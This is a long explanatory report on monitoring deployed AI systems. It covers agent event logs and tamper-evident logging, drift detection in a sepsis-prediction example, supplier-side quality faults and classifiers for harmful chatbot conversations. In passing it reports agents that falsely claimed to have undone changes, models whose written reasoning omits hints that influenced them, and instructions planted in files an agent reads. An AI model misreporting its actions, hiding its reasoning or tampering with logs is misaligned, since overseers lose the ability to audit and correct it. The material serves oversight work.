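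The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA make similar recommendations in their more recent *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI. The agencies advise organisations to write down the intended response to each defined scenario and build infrastructure that enforces it automatically. They also recommend agreeing on indicators and severity scores before an incident. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they may also apply to deployers.

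A monitor can also fail. If the nightly comparison doesn't run, the dashboard may show zero wrongful deletions, as it would after a night with none. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. The company in the running example could treat a missing result as a breach and suspend the agent's deletions until the comparison runs again.

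Participants in the NIST workshops also mentioned two ways indicators can mislead. One is Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less informative once people are under pressure to improve it. If the head of operations gets a bonus for keeping wrongful deletions low, he may start classifying doubtful cases as approved clean-ups. The other is the streetlight effect, looking where data is easy to get. Pop-up surveys are easy to run, but one participant expected most users to ignore them and only unhappy ones to respond.

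### The monitoring plan in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include programs that screen job applicants, to monitor them. A provider must have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data from deployers and other sources throughout the system's life, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must exist before the system goes on the market. The database agent in the running example would probably not count as high-risk.

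The provider of hiring software might compare how often employers invite equally qualified men and women to an interview. If only the employers know whom they invited, the provider can't calculate this from its own records. Its monitoring plan therefore has to specify what data employers will send, how often, and who will examine it. Some employers will not want to share these figures, so the provider should settle this in the contract.

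Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has published non-binding guides to these duties, with separate volumes on monitoring, logs and serious incidents. A provider will need to plan for all three together, because the same event log supplies the monitoring figures and the evidence after an incident. The European Commission was due to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. It later proposed to replace the template with guidance, which would give providers more freedom but make their plans harder to compare.

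The duties don't apply yet. For hiring programs, the original date was August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### What an investigator needs from the event log

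An indicator can show that an unapproved deletion occurred, but the team needs a detailed event log to find out why. For an agent, the log should contain at least the following:

| Record | In the running example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, the agent program, the reviewer and their settings | Had anyone changed the system since the trials? |
| Instructions | The provider's and the company's standing instructions to the agent | Did the agent break a rule, or was there no rule? |
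| Inputs | The user's request and every file the agent read | Did a file contain misleading text or an attacker's instructions? |
| Tool calls | Each command, the database's reply and the number of records affected | What did the agent do, and what did it learn from the result? |
| Approvals | Each decision by the reviewer or a user, and the information behind it | Did the reviewer know enough to judge the command? |
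| Permissions | The credential behind each command and what it allowed at the time | Why was the agent able to do this? |
| Timestamps | The start and end of each step | Did the reviewer's block arrive before the deletion began? |

The log needs to include the full text of the instructions, because a reference to a file won't show what they were if someone later edits the file. It also needs to include the replies to the agent's commands, because the command "delete trial_accounts" looks the same whether the table held 200 invented customers or 9,000 real ones.

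Engineers can often reproduce an error in ordinary software by repeating the same steps, but this is less reliable for AI. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 described incidents as difficult to reproduce. If an agent deletes the wrong table in 2% of runs, there is a 67% chance that 20 repetitions will all go well. If a repetition does go wrong, it shows an error the agent can make, but the investigator still has to find out what happened in the original run.

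Several programs write parts of the log, and their clocks may differ. Suppose the reviewer's log records a block at 14:03:05 and the database's log records the deletion at 14:03:06. The database may have carried out the deletion despite the block, or the reviewer's clock may be three seconds slow, in which case the block came at 14:03:08, after the deletion had begun. These faults require different repairs. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops also reported difficulties with logging across distributed infrastructure. The company should synchronise the clocks and give each command an identifier that every program copies into its log.

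### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Users have reported agents that falsely claimed to have undone a change, so an agent's own summary is weak evidence. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on the logs of the systems it acts on. In the running example, those are the logs of the database and the cloud provider. PocketOS also shows why the company should store these logs separately from the data, since a log in the same volume would disappear with the data.

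Similarly, one of NIST's principles for identifying and authorising agents is to record an agent's actions in a tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to chain its records together. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. For each record r, the logging program calculates

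hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

so that each fingerprint depends on the record and on the previous fingerprint. If someone changes record 50, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An agent that could rewrite the whole log could also recalculate all the fingerprints. The company should therefore send the latest fingerprint to another system every few minutes. This makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't help if the agent can feed false information into the log to begin with.

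An investigator may also need the system itself. The Vanguard USA reports that the federal agencies recommend preserving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's operating environment to the extent an investigation requires. A deployer usually can't do this because only the provider has the weights. ExecutiveGov notes that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may each control part of the technical record. Workshop participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, notification of incidents and commitments on evidence. These terms are harder for a company to negotiate after it has lost its data.

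### How long to keep it

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system in use. The Act does not list what most systems must log, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the log must include the times of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. These duties apply from the same postponed dates as the monitoring plan.

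Whether six months is enough depends on how long problems take to come to light. In recent examples from TechRadar's article, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach. Logs kept for 30 days would have been gone in every case, but six months would have been enough. However, Mitiga's co-founder has a commercial interest in longer retention, and the examples include only problems that someone found, so the slowest cases may still be undiscovered.

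Some harms take longer to notice. The developer whose agent chose an expensive database didn't notice for six months. By then, a company that kept logs only for the legal minimum could have deleted the record of that decision. Unfair treatment by a hiring program may become visible only after a year of applications. The company should set a separate retention period for each hazard, based on how long its indicators would take to reveal the problem.

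There is little agreement on the format of these logs, and what evidence to keep remains an open question. ISO/IEC began work on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which European standards bodies planned to adopt in support of the Act. In the United States, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. NIST published the report in November and lists monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among future activities.

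MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may update its guide to log management, or write additional resources, to cover events in a model's life cycle, the origin of data and forensic evidence. The plan has no deadlines, and companies can't wait for it, because after an incident they can't go back and record evidence they didn't collect at the time. In a conference abstract from NIST (2026), one workshop speaker includes prompt logs and baselines for a model's behaviour among the things to set up in advance.

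### The conflict with privacy

A log that contains everything an investigator might want also contains the company's most sensitive data. It can also cause overdue erasure, one of the hazards in the analysis. If a customer asks the company to erase her record, the agent may read the record and delete it but leave a full copy in the log for six months.

MeriTalk reports that the workshop's participants recognised this conflict between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records and protecting the information in them. One compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. For example, the company could keep versions, permissions, timestamps and record counts for a year. It could encrypt the text of requests and replies, and delete it after 90 days unless an investigation is under way. The text would still have been available in the 72-day and 84-day cases above, but not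 in the four-month one. The company would also have to leave the contents of erased records out of the log from the start.

Even with names removed, timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help outsiders identify its user, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. They also cite legal obstacles to sharing logs. A deployer may need a customer's consent to pass her data to the provider, and a provider's privacy commitments to business customers may prevent it from sharing their data.

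Providers can learn from conversations without having employees read them. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation while leaving out private details. It then groups similar summaries, describes each group, and discards groups that contain too few people. Analysts see the remaining groups arranged by topic. Without seeing anyone's request, they might learn that many people use Claude to clean up databases.

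This is useful for finding uses that the provider didn't expect, which an analysis before release tends to miss. It is less useful for rare hazards. If ten users lose data in a million conversations and the minimum group size is 50, those ten won't appear as a group. Lowering the minimum would make them visible but also easier to identify. Clio's developers, whom Rao and colleagues quote, call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. They also caution that Clio can't definitively determine what users intended, and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems.

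Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't retain their prompts and outputs. The provider then can't investigate an incident from its own records, and the customer's event log may be the only record of it. Monitoring figures also become less representative. Suppose these customers account for 30% of sessions and mostly run agents, with ten harmful events per 100,000 sessions, while everyone else has one per 100,000. The true average is 3.7 per 100,000, but a provider that examines only retained sessions will measure a rate of one.

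The provider could instead have a program count suspicious commands as they occur and then discard the text. This preserves privacy, but the provider can't later check whether the program counted correctly. The customer can check a sample against its own log, and the contract also needs to cover this.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act, which can help an investigator tell apart scenarios that lead to the same command. If the agent wrote "trial accounts are test data" before deleting the table, it probably misunderstood the table's name. If it wrote "this is the test copy", it probably mistook the whole database for a test copy. This reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation from the agent, because it was part of the input when the agent drafted the command.

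ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants considered records of this kind a technical priority, since ordinary network monitoring may miss, for example, instructions planted in a file. But the written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the model. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Still, if an agent never mentioned a table's name, an investigator shouldn't conclude that the name had no influence.

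Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the sentence that matters. Where the full text is available, it can repeat customers' personal data, so it needs the same protection as the rest of the log.

The investigator can compare the agent's reasoning with the other records. If the agent wrote that it had checked "trial_accounts" for paying customers, the database log should contain a query for them. If the log is complete and has no such query, the agent never made the check.

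## Detecting drift and loss of performance

A team can use an event log to explain a single wrong deletion, but a product may also get worse gradually, with no event that stands out. Drift is a change after release in the inputs a product receives, or in the relation between those inputs and the correct outputs. To detect it, a team compares records from different periods and decides whether they differ by more than chance would produce. One example is a hospital program that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

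### Three kinds of shift

Let x be what the program knows about a patient, such as age, temperature and laboratory results, and let y be whether the patient develops sepsis. The program estimates P(y|x), the probability of sepsis given that information. Three things can change:

- In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, the hospital starts to admit more young adults.
- In a label shift, P(y) changes, but patients with sepsis look the same as before, and so do patients without it. For example, sepsis becomes more common during a bad winter.
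- In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes because the same signs now mean something else. For example, a new strain of bacteria makes a mild fever more dangerous.

A label shift usually changes P(y|x) as well. Suppose 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without sepsis have a high temperature. If 5% of all patients have sepsis, a patient with a high temperature has a 30% chance of having sepsis. If the share with sepsis doubles to 10%, that chance rises to 47%. A program that still reports 30% understates the risk, although it may still rank patients correctly.

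Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use sepsis to show that some shifts do no harm and some harmful shifts leave the inputs unchanged. The following figures are invented but follow their example:

| | Before | More young patients | New strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are young | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| True risk for young patients | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| True risk for old patients | 10% | 10% | 10% |
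| Program's estimate for young patients | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Program's estimate for old patients | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all patients who develop sepsis | 6% | 4% | 9% |

When more young patients arrive, the inputs change a lot, but every estimate is still correct. When the new strain arrives, the inputs and the program's estimates look exactly as they did before, but the program now understates the risk for young patients by a factor of four. The hospital can discover this only by checking which patients developed sepsis.

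A covariate shift can also do harm. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a population much older than the one in the training data. The program was trained on few patients that old, so its estimates for them may be poor.

### Comparing two periods

A common measure of change in the inputs is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts the values of one input into bins. If eᵢ is the share of the reference data in bin i and aᵢ is the share of the new data, then

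PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

With one bin for young patients and one for old, the first shift in the table gives

0.25 × ln(0.75 / 0.5) − 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.27

This is above the usual threshold of 0.2, so the harmless shift causes an alarm. The new strain gives a PSI of zero.

The threshold also ignores sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bins and n is the number of new records. With ten bins and 50 patients a day, the average is 0.18, which is close to the threshold. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset with 14 inputs and no drift. PSI raised an alarm every day with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than one with 250. The rest of the paper is less reliable. For example,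 it reports that a stricter threshold substantially reduced the false alarms of three other tests, but its tables give the same counts with and without the stricter threshold.

A two-sample test does take sample size into account. It calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same population. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

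D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of each sample with a value of x or less. For two samples of n patients each, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.136 when n is 200. If the share of patients under 50 rises from 50% to 75% between samples of that size, D is at least 0.25, so the test detects the change.

Images and text can't be ordered by a single value, so an analyst can use a neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers, then measure the distance between the average lists of the two samples. She can then shuffle the items between the samples to test whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, pooled 200 old and 200 new X-rays and divided them at random into two groups of 200, 999 times. If b of these random divisions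 give a distance at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000.

A small p-value does not mean that the change is large. With a million records, a test will detect a difference too small to matter.

### Adding up small changes

Comparing one week with another can miss a small increase that persists. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

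Here xₜ is the measurement in period t, μ is its normal average, and k is a margin that allows for ordinary variation. The sum S never falls below zero, so a long good period can't offset a later bad one. The team gets an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the program normally misses four sepsis cases a week. The hospital wants to detect an increase of two, so it sets k to half of that, which is the usual choice. With μ = 4, k = 1 and h = 6, the sum grows by the number of missed cases minus five:

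| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The alarm comes in week 7. No single week looks alarming, and a rule that reacted only to ten missed cases in a week would not have triggered. With h = 3, the alarm would have come a week earlier, but false alarms would be more frequent. After a lasting increase of size d, the delay is roughly h/(d − k) weeks. If the average rises from four to six missed cases a week, S grows by about one a week and takes six or seven weeks to exceed 6.

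### The cost of looking every day

A hospital that tests at the 5% level accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it repeats the test every day for 30 days and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

Testing many inputs also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 14 independent inputs, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a single day is 51%. The hospital could divide the 5% by the number of tests, but each test would then be much less sensitive, and the hospital would have to know in advance how many tests it will ever run.

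Sequential tests accumulate evidence in a way that allows any number of looks. Prinster and colleagues explain one kind as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each new patient, the monitor calculates a score for how strange the result is, such as the gap between the program's estimate and the outcome. It then calculates p, the share of scores so far that are at least as large. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bettor who expects strange results multiplies her wealth by

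1 − (p − 0.5)

so a p of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Without a change, the average multiplier is 1, and she can't expect to gain. The probability that her wealth *ever* reaches c is then at most 1/c. If the hospital sets the alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the monitor runs for decades. After a change, nine results in a row with a p of 0.1 would be enough, because 1.4^9 is about 20.7.

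The bettor may lose money while she waits for a change. If she has lost 90% of her wealth when the change comes, she needs 16 such results in a row instead of nine. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) criticises a common betting strategy for a similar reason. The strategy is designed to match the best constant bet over the whole period, which is a poor target if the change comes late.

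A second problem is that new patients enter the comparison group. Suppose 5% of the first 1,000 scores are very high, and a change raises the share to 50%. After another 1,000 patients, 27.5% of all scores are very high, so such a score no longer looks unusual. Comparing every new score with a fixed reference sample solves this, but the monitor then has to allow for errors in that sample, which can make a change harder to detect. The method in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids this allowance by calculating exactly how likely each rank of the next score is, given the earlier ranks, if nothing has changed. The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below the chosen limit, even with a small sample.

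Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, offer a different guarantee. A new bettor with a wealth of 1 joins at every step, and the alarm depends on the total wealth of all the bettors:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (multiplier at step t)

If the threshold is 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations. False alarms will eventually happen, but the losses of early bettors no longer delay the detection of a late change. A hospital that plans to use its program for years may prefer this, because it can plan for an occasional false alarm. Strictly, the guarantee holds only as the reference sample becomes very large, but 30 observations were enough in the experiments.

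The bettor may also change what she looks for, provided she places each bet before seeing the next observation. This is useful for text, where nobody knows in advance what will change. In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. A language model looked for phrases that had become more common and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. This method detected the change faster than monitors that used a fixed measure.

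### Correct answers that arrive late or never

In the CUSUM example, the hospital learns of missed cases only after doctors diagnose the patients. This may take days for sepsis. For a program that predicts whether a tumour will return, it may take years, and the wait delays detection of a drop in performance by the same amount. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable correct answers among the barriers to monitoring, and cite research describing these answers as often late, costly or unavailable.

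Automation can also remove the human readings used to check a program. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses programs that clear normal X-rays in Britain without a radiologist. A hospital would normally compare radiologists' readings to find errors, but it can't do this for images that no radiologist has read. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in a sample of 300 would give 95% confidence that the program misses something in fewer than 1% of cleared images. If it clears 50,000 images a year, it could still make nearly 500 errors a year.

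A small sample is more informative when combined with automatic estimates. Suppose a second program estimates that the sepsis program missed sepsis in 3% of last month's 10,000 patients. Nurses check the records of 500 of these patients and find that the true share is 5%, while the second program's estimate for the same 500 is 3%. The hospital can add the two-point difference to the estimate for all 10,000. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies a sequential test to running estimates of the program's average error since release. The alarm goes off only when the error rises too far above its normal level, so an influx of young patients alone wouldn't trigger it.

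Tests on the inputs require no answers, so they can give an early warning and help a hospital decide when to pay for checking. However, they can't detect the new strain. Prinster and colleagues therefore run two monitors, one on the inputs alone and one that also uses the outcomes. If the inputs change only mildly, the second monitor adapts and raises no alarm. If the second monitor raises an alarm and the first does not, the relation between signs and sepsis has probably changed. The hospital can use this comparison to identify the kind of shift it faces, but the second monitor has to wait for the outcomes.

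### Warnings that change the outcome

Even outcomes that are known quickly can mislead, because doctors who act on a correct warning may prevent the event it predicted. Suppose the program flags 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat them early and prevent 200 cases. The hospital then records sepsis in only 10% of the flagged patients, although the program correctly identified 300 who were in danger. The program therefore appears less accurate as doctors prevent more cases.

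The supplier could make this much worse by retraining the program on these records. The new version would learn that patients with these signs rarely develop sepsis, and would stop flagging them. Doctors would then stop treating these patients early, and the 200 cases that early treatment had been preventing would occur.

The error can also make the program look more accurate than it is. Doctors order more tests for flagged patients and so diagnose more sepsis among them, while mild cases among other patients go unrecorded.

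*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites the argument that an effective model *should* change the world, so a shift in the data can be a sign of success. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat every rise in apparent false alarms as a fault. It can first record the program's warnings without showing them to doctors, and use the results as a baseline. But the baseline will go out of date as patients and treatments change. Withholding a random share of warnings would provide a current comparison, though this is hard to justify for a deadly condition. It might be acceptable for patients just above the warning threshold, if doctors don't know whether early treatment helps them.

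The hospital should at least record which flagged patients received treatment, and when. It can also track sepsis deaths among all its patients, since early treatment should reduce them. Other changes in care also affect the number of deaths, so the hospital can't tell from that number alone whether the program is working.

### Evidence from hospitals

The best-known warning about software that predicts sepsis concerns a model from Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software. Studies usually report the model's accuracy as the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. *Patient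 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across several tests of the model.

The model may never have worked well at some of these hospitals, so these results don't establish drift, though they are often mentioned in discussions of it. They do show that a hospital can't rely on a supplier's figures and needs its own baseline.

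Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, while the second trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The share of alerts that were correct was low, so most institutions would still have to deal with many false alerts.

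When a condition is rare, a program with a good AUC can still have a low share of correct alerts. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the program flags 80% of them and 10% of the others. It flags 24 patients with sepsis and 97 without, so about 20% of its alerts are correct. If sepsis becomes rarer, this share will fall even if the program still flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. A team that monitors only this share could mistake the fall for a decline in the program's performance.

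In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 reached a Canadian hospital group. The average AUC of their program, which looked for 14 conditions, hardly changed during the first wave, but a test that combined the images with the program's outputs detected the new disease, with some delay.

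Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures alone are a poor way to detect drift. This is true, but a hospital mainly wants to know about drift that affects patients, and a stable AUC could mean that the program was still working well. But a score on 14 conditions doesn't show whether the program was useful for patients with a new disease, so the alarm was a good reason to check. The researchers did not correct their p-values for repeated testing, so a hospital that copied the method would get more false alarms than the 5% level suggests.

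The researchers also changed the mix of patients artificially. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. It never detected an increase in the share of men with 500 images in each sample, but detected a 40% increase with 4,000. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, by which time the program could have harmed many patients. Results for single conditions were more sensitive than averages over all 14, which tend to hide a decline in one of them.

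Badea and colleagues tested whether an alarm indicates harm. The X-ray classifier they used turns an image into a list of numbers h and then calculates its outputs as Wh + b, where W and b are fixed. Adding a change δ to h leaves the outputs the same if Wδ = 0. The researchers made six such changes, none of which could affect a patient. A monitor on h raised an alarm for all six, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

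They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as by adding blur or noise. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average change in the program's probabilities best predicted how much its probability estimates worsened, while the internal signals predicted this no better than simple guesses based on the training data. This supports monitoring outputs as well as inputs. However, both classifiers fell below the accuracy the study had required in advance, and artificial blur may not resemble the changes that occur in hospitals.

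Many hospitals don't look for drift at all. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those that did lacked continuous drift detection. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for surveillance after release. Some manufacturers may monitor without such a plan, and others may have a plan but not follow it, so neither figure measures how many failing products go unnoticed.

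### When the supplier changes the service

A hospital can usually find out which version of a sepsis program it runs, but a company that uses a language model over the internet has less control because the supplier can change the servers, settings or surrounding software without changing the model's name.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand and attributes the decline to infrastructure bugs alone:

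- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely words probable. Some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others received code with obvious errors.
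- In late August, new code exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The system sometimes discarded the most probable next word. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until engineers removed it.

During the first fault, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so a few people had much worse service than average.

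Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first, but it learned of the problem from users' complaints. It gives several reasons. The evaluations were noisy and did not capture what users experienced, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints increased on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's change in traffic.

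The first fault was hard to detect from average results. Suppose Claude normally completes 90% of test tasks but only 60% on the wrong servers. When 0.8% of requests go there, the average falls by 0.24 percentage points, and an evaluation would need about 120,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. When 16% go there, the average falls by 4.8 points, and about 300 tasks would be enough. Comparing results server by server would have made the fault much easier to find, since the difference between servers would have been 30 points from the start. The test tasks also have to pass through the same servers as customers' requests. By the time of the postmortem, Anthropic had developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions. It promised to keep improving them and to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

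Similar problems occurred the following spring. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints about Claude's performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the problems to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, a new instruction to write concisely reduced the quality of Claude's code.

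Again, the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction to write briefly had passed several weeks of testing, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, performance fell by 3% on one of them. Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three changes by 20 April, and promised broader evaluations and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality.

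Two of the three changes were deliberate, and Anthropic had explained the first to users in the product. In the running example, the company has an indicator that compares the model in use with the model in the trials. It would have shown no difference, because the model was the same. The company would also have to record the agent program's version and settings, and even these would not reveal a fault on the supplier's servers.

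A monitor can correctly detect a change that improves a service. Zhou and colleagues monitored an AI scribe, a program that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department of a San Francisco hospital. They used notes from the 60 days before and after a known update, but point out that suppliers often don't announce updates. Their adaptive monitors detected the change faster than fixed ones. The questions proposed by the language model suggested that doctors spent less effort restructuring the drafts and removing unnecessary text after the update. Many of the department's doctors agreed that the notes had improved, so the right response to the alarm was to keep the update.

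A company can monitor its supplier by sending the same test requests every night. Suppose the coding agent receives 100 clean-up requests on a copy of the database, and five normally fail. The team uses a CUSUM with μ = 5, k = 1.5 and h = 9. If a change by the supplier raises the average to eight failures, the sum grows by 1.5 a night on average and the alarm goes off after about six nights. Because the requests stay the same, a change in what the company's programmers ask for can't cause the alarm. The test also can't show how the agent handles new kinds of requests, so the team should check a random sample of real ones too.

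Neither check would reliably detect a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, since on average fewer than one of the 100 nightly requests would encounter it. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find and fix the problems in 2026. The company should therefore give its programmers an easy way to report odd behaviour, and attach the time and the relevant part of the event log to each report. If several reports begin on the same day, the team can ask the supplier what changed.

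## Detecting harmful behaviour in chatbots and agents

The worst things a chatbot does are much rarer than a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has a million conversations a day and does serious harm in 100 of them, for example by confirming a user's delusion or encouraging self-harm. If the provider scores every conversation as good or bad, these 100 lower the share of good conversations by only 0.01 percentage points. An update that doubled the number of harmful conversations but made ordinary answers clearer could still raise that share by a full percentage point.

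The provider has to look for severe cases separately, because a test of normal size doesn't contain them. Testers need 30,000 conversations without harm to show with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below one in 10,000 (the 3/n rule). Counting each harmful conversation as a thousand bad ones doesn't solve the problem, because the weighted average would then depend on the cases missing from the test.

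### Automated classifiers

A classifier is a program that labels each conversation as harmful or harmless. It can process every conversation within seconds, but it finds only the kinds of harm its developers defined, and it makes mistakes even on those. Suppose it flags 95% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
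| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are right, or 0.9%. The sepsis alerts had the same problem, but harmful conversations are far rarer than sepsis. If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r the share of those that the classifier flags (its recall) and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags, then the share of flags that are right (its precision) is

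πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate f would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500. Raising the detection rate r to 100% would add only five correct flags.

The provider can make the classifier stricter. If it then flags 60% of the harmful conversations and 0.05% of the others, about 11% of its flags are correct, but it misses 40 harmful conversations instead of five. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same trade-off. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

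The 95% figure is also hard to check. The five missed conversations are among about 990,000 that the classifier did not flag, so someone who read 1,000 of those every day would find one about every 200 days. In practice the figure has to come from examples that people labelled in advance, and these may be more obvious than the conversations the classifier processes in use.

### Review in stages

At ten minutes each, people would need almost 1,700 hours to read the conversations flagged in one day. The usual response is to have a slower and more expensive model examine them in full first, so that people read only the ones it passes on. If this model passes on 90% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the harmless ones, about 285 remain, and 30% of them are harmful. Six people could read these in a day.

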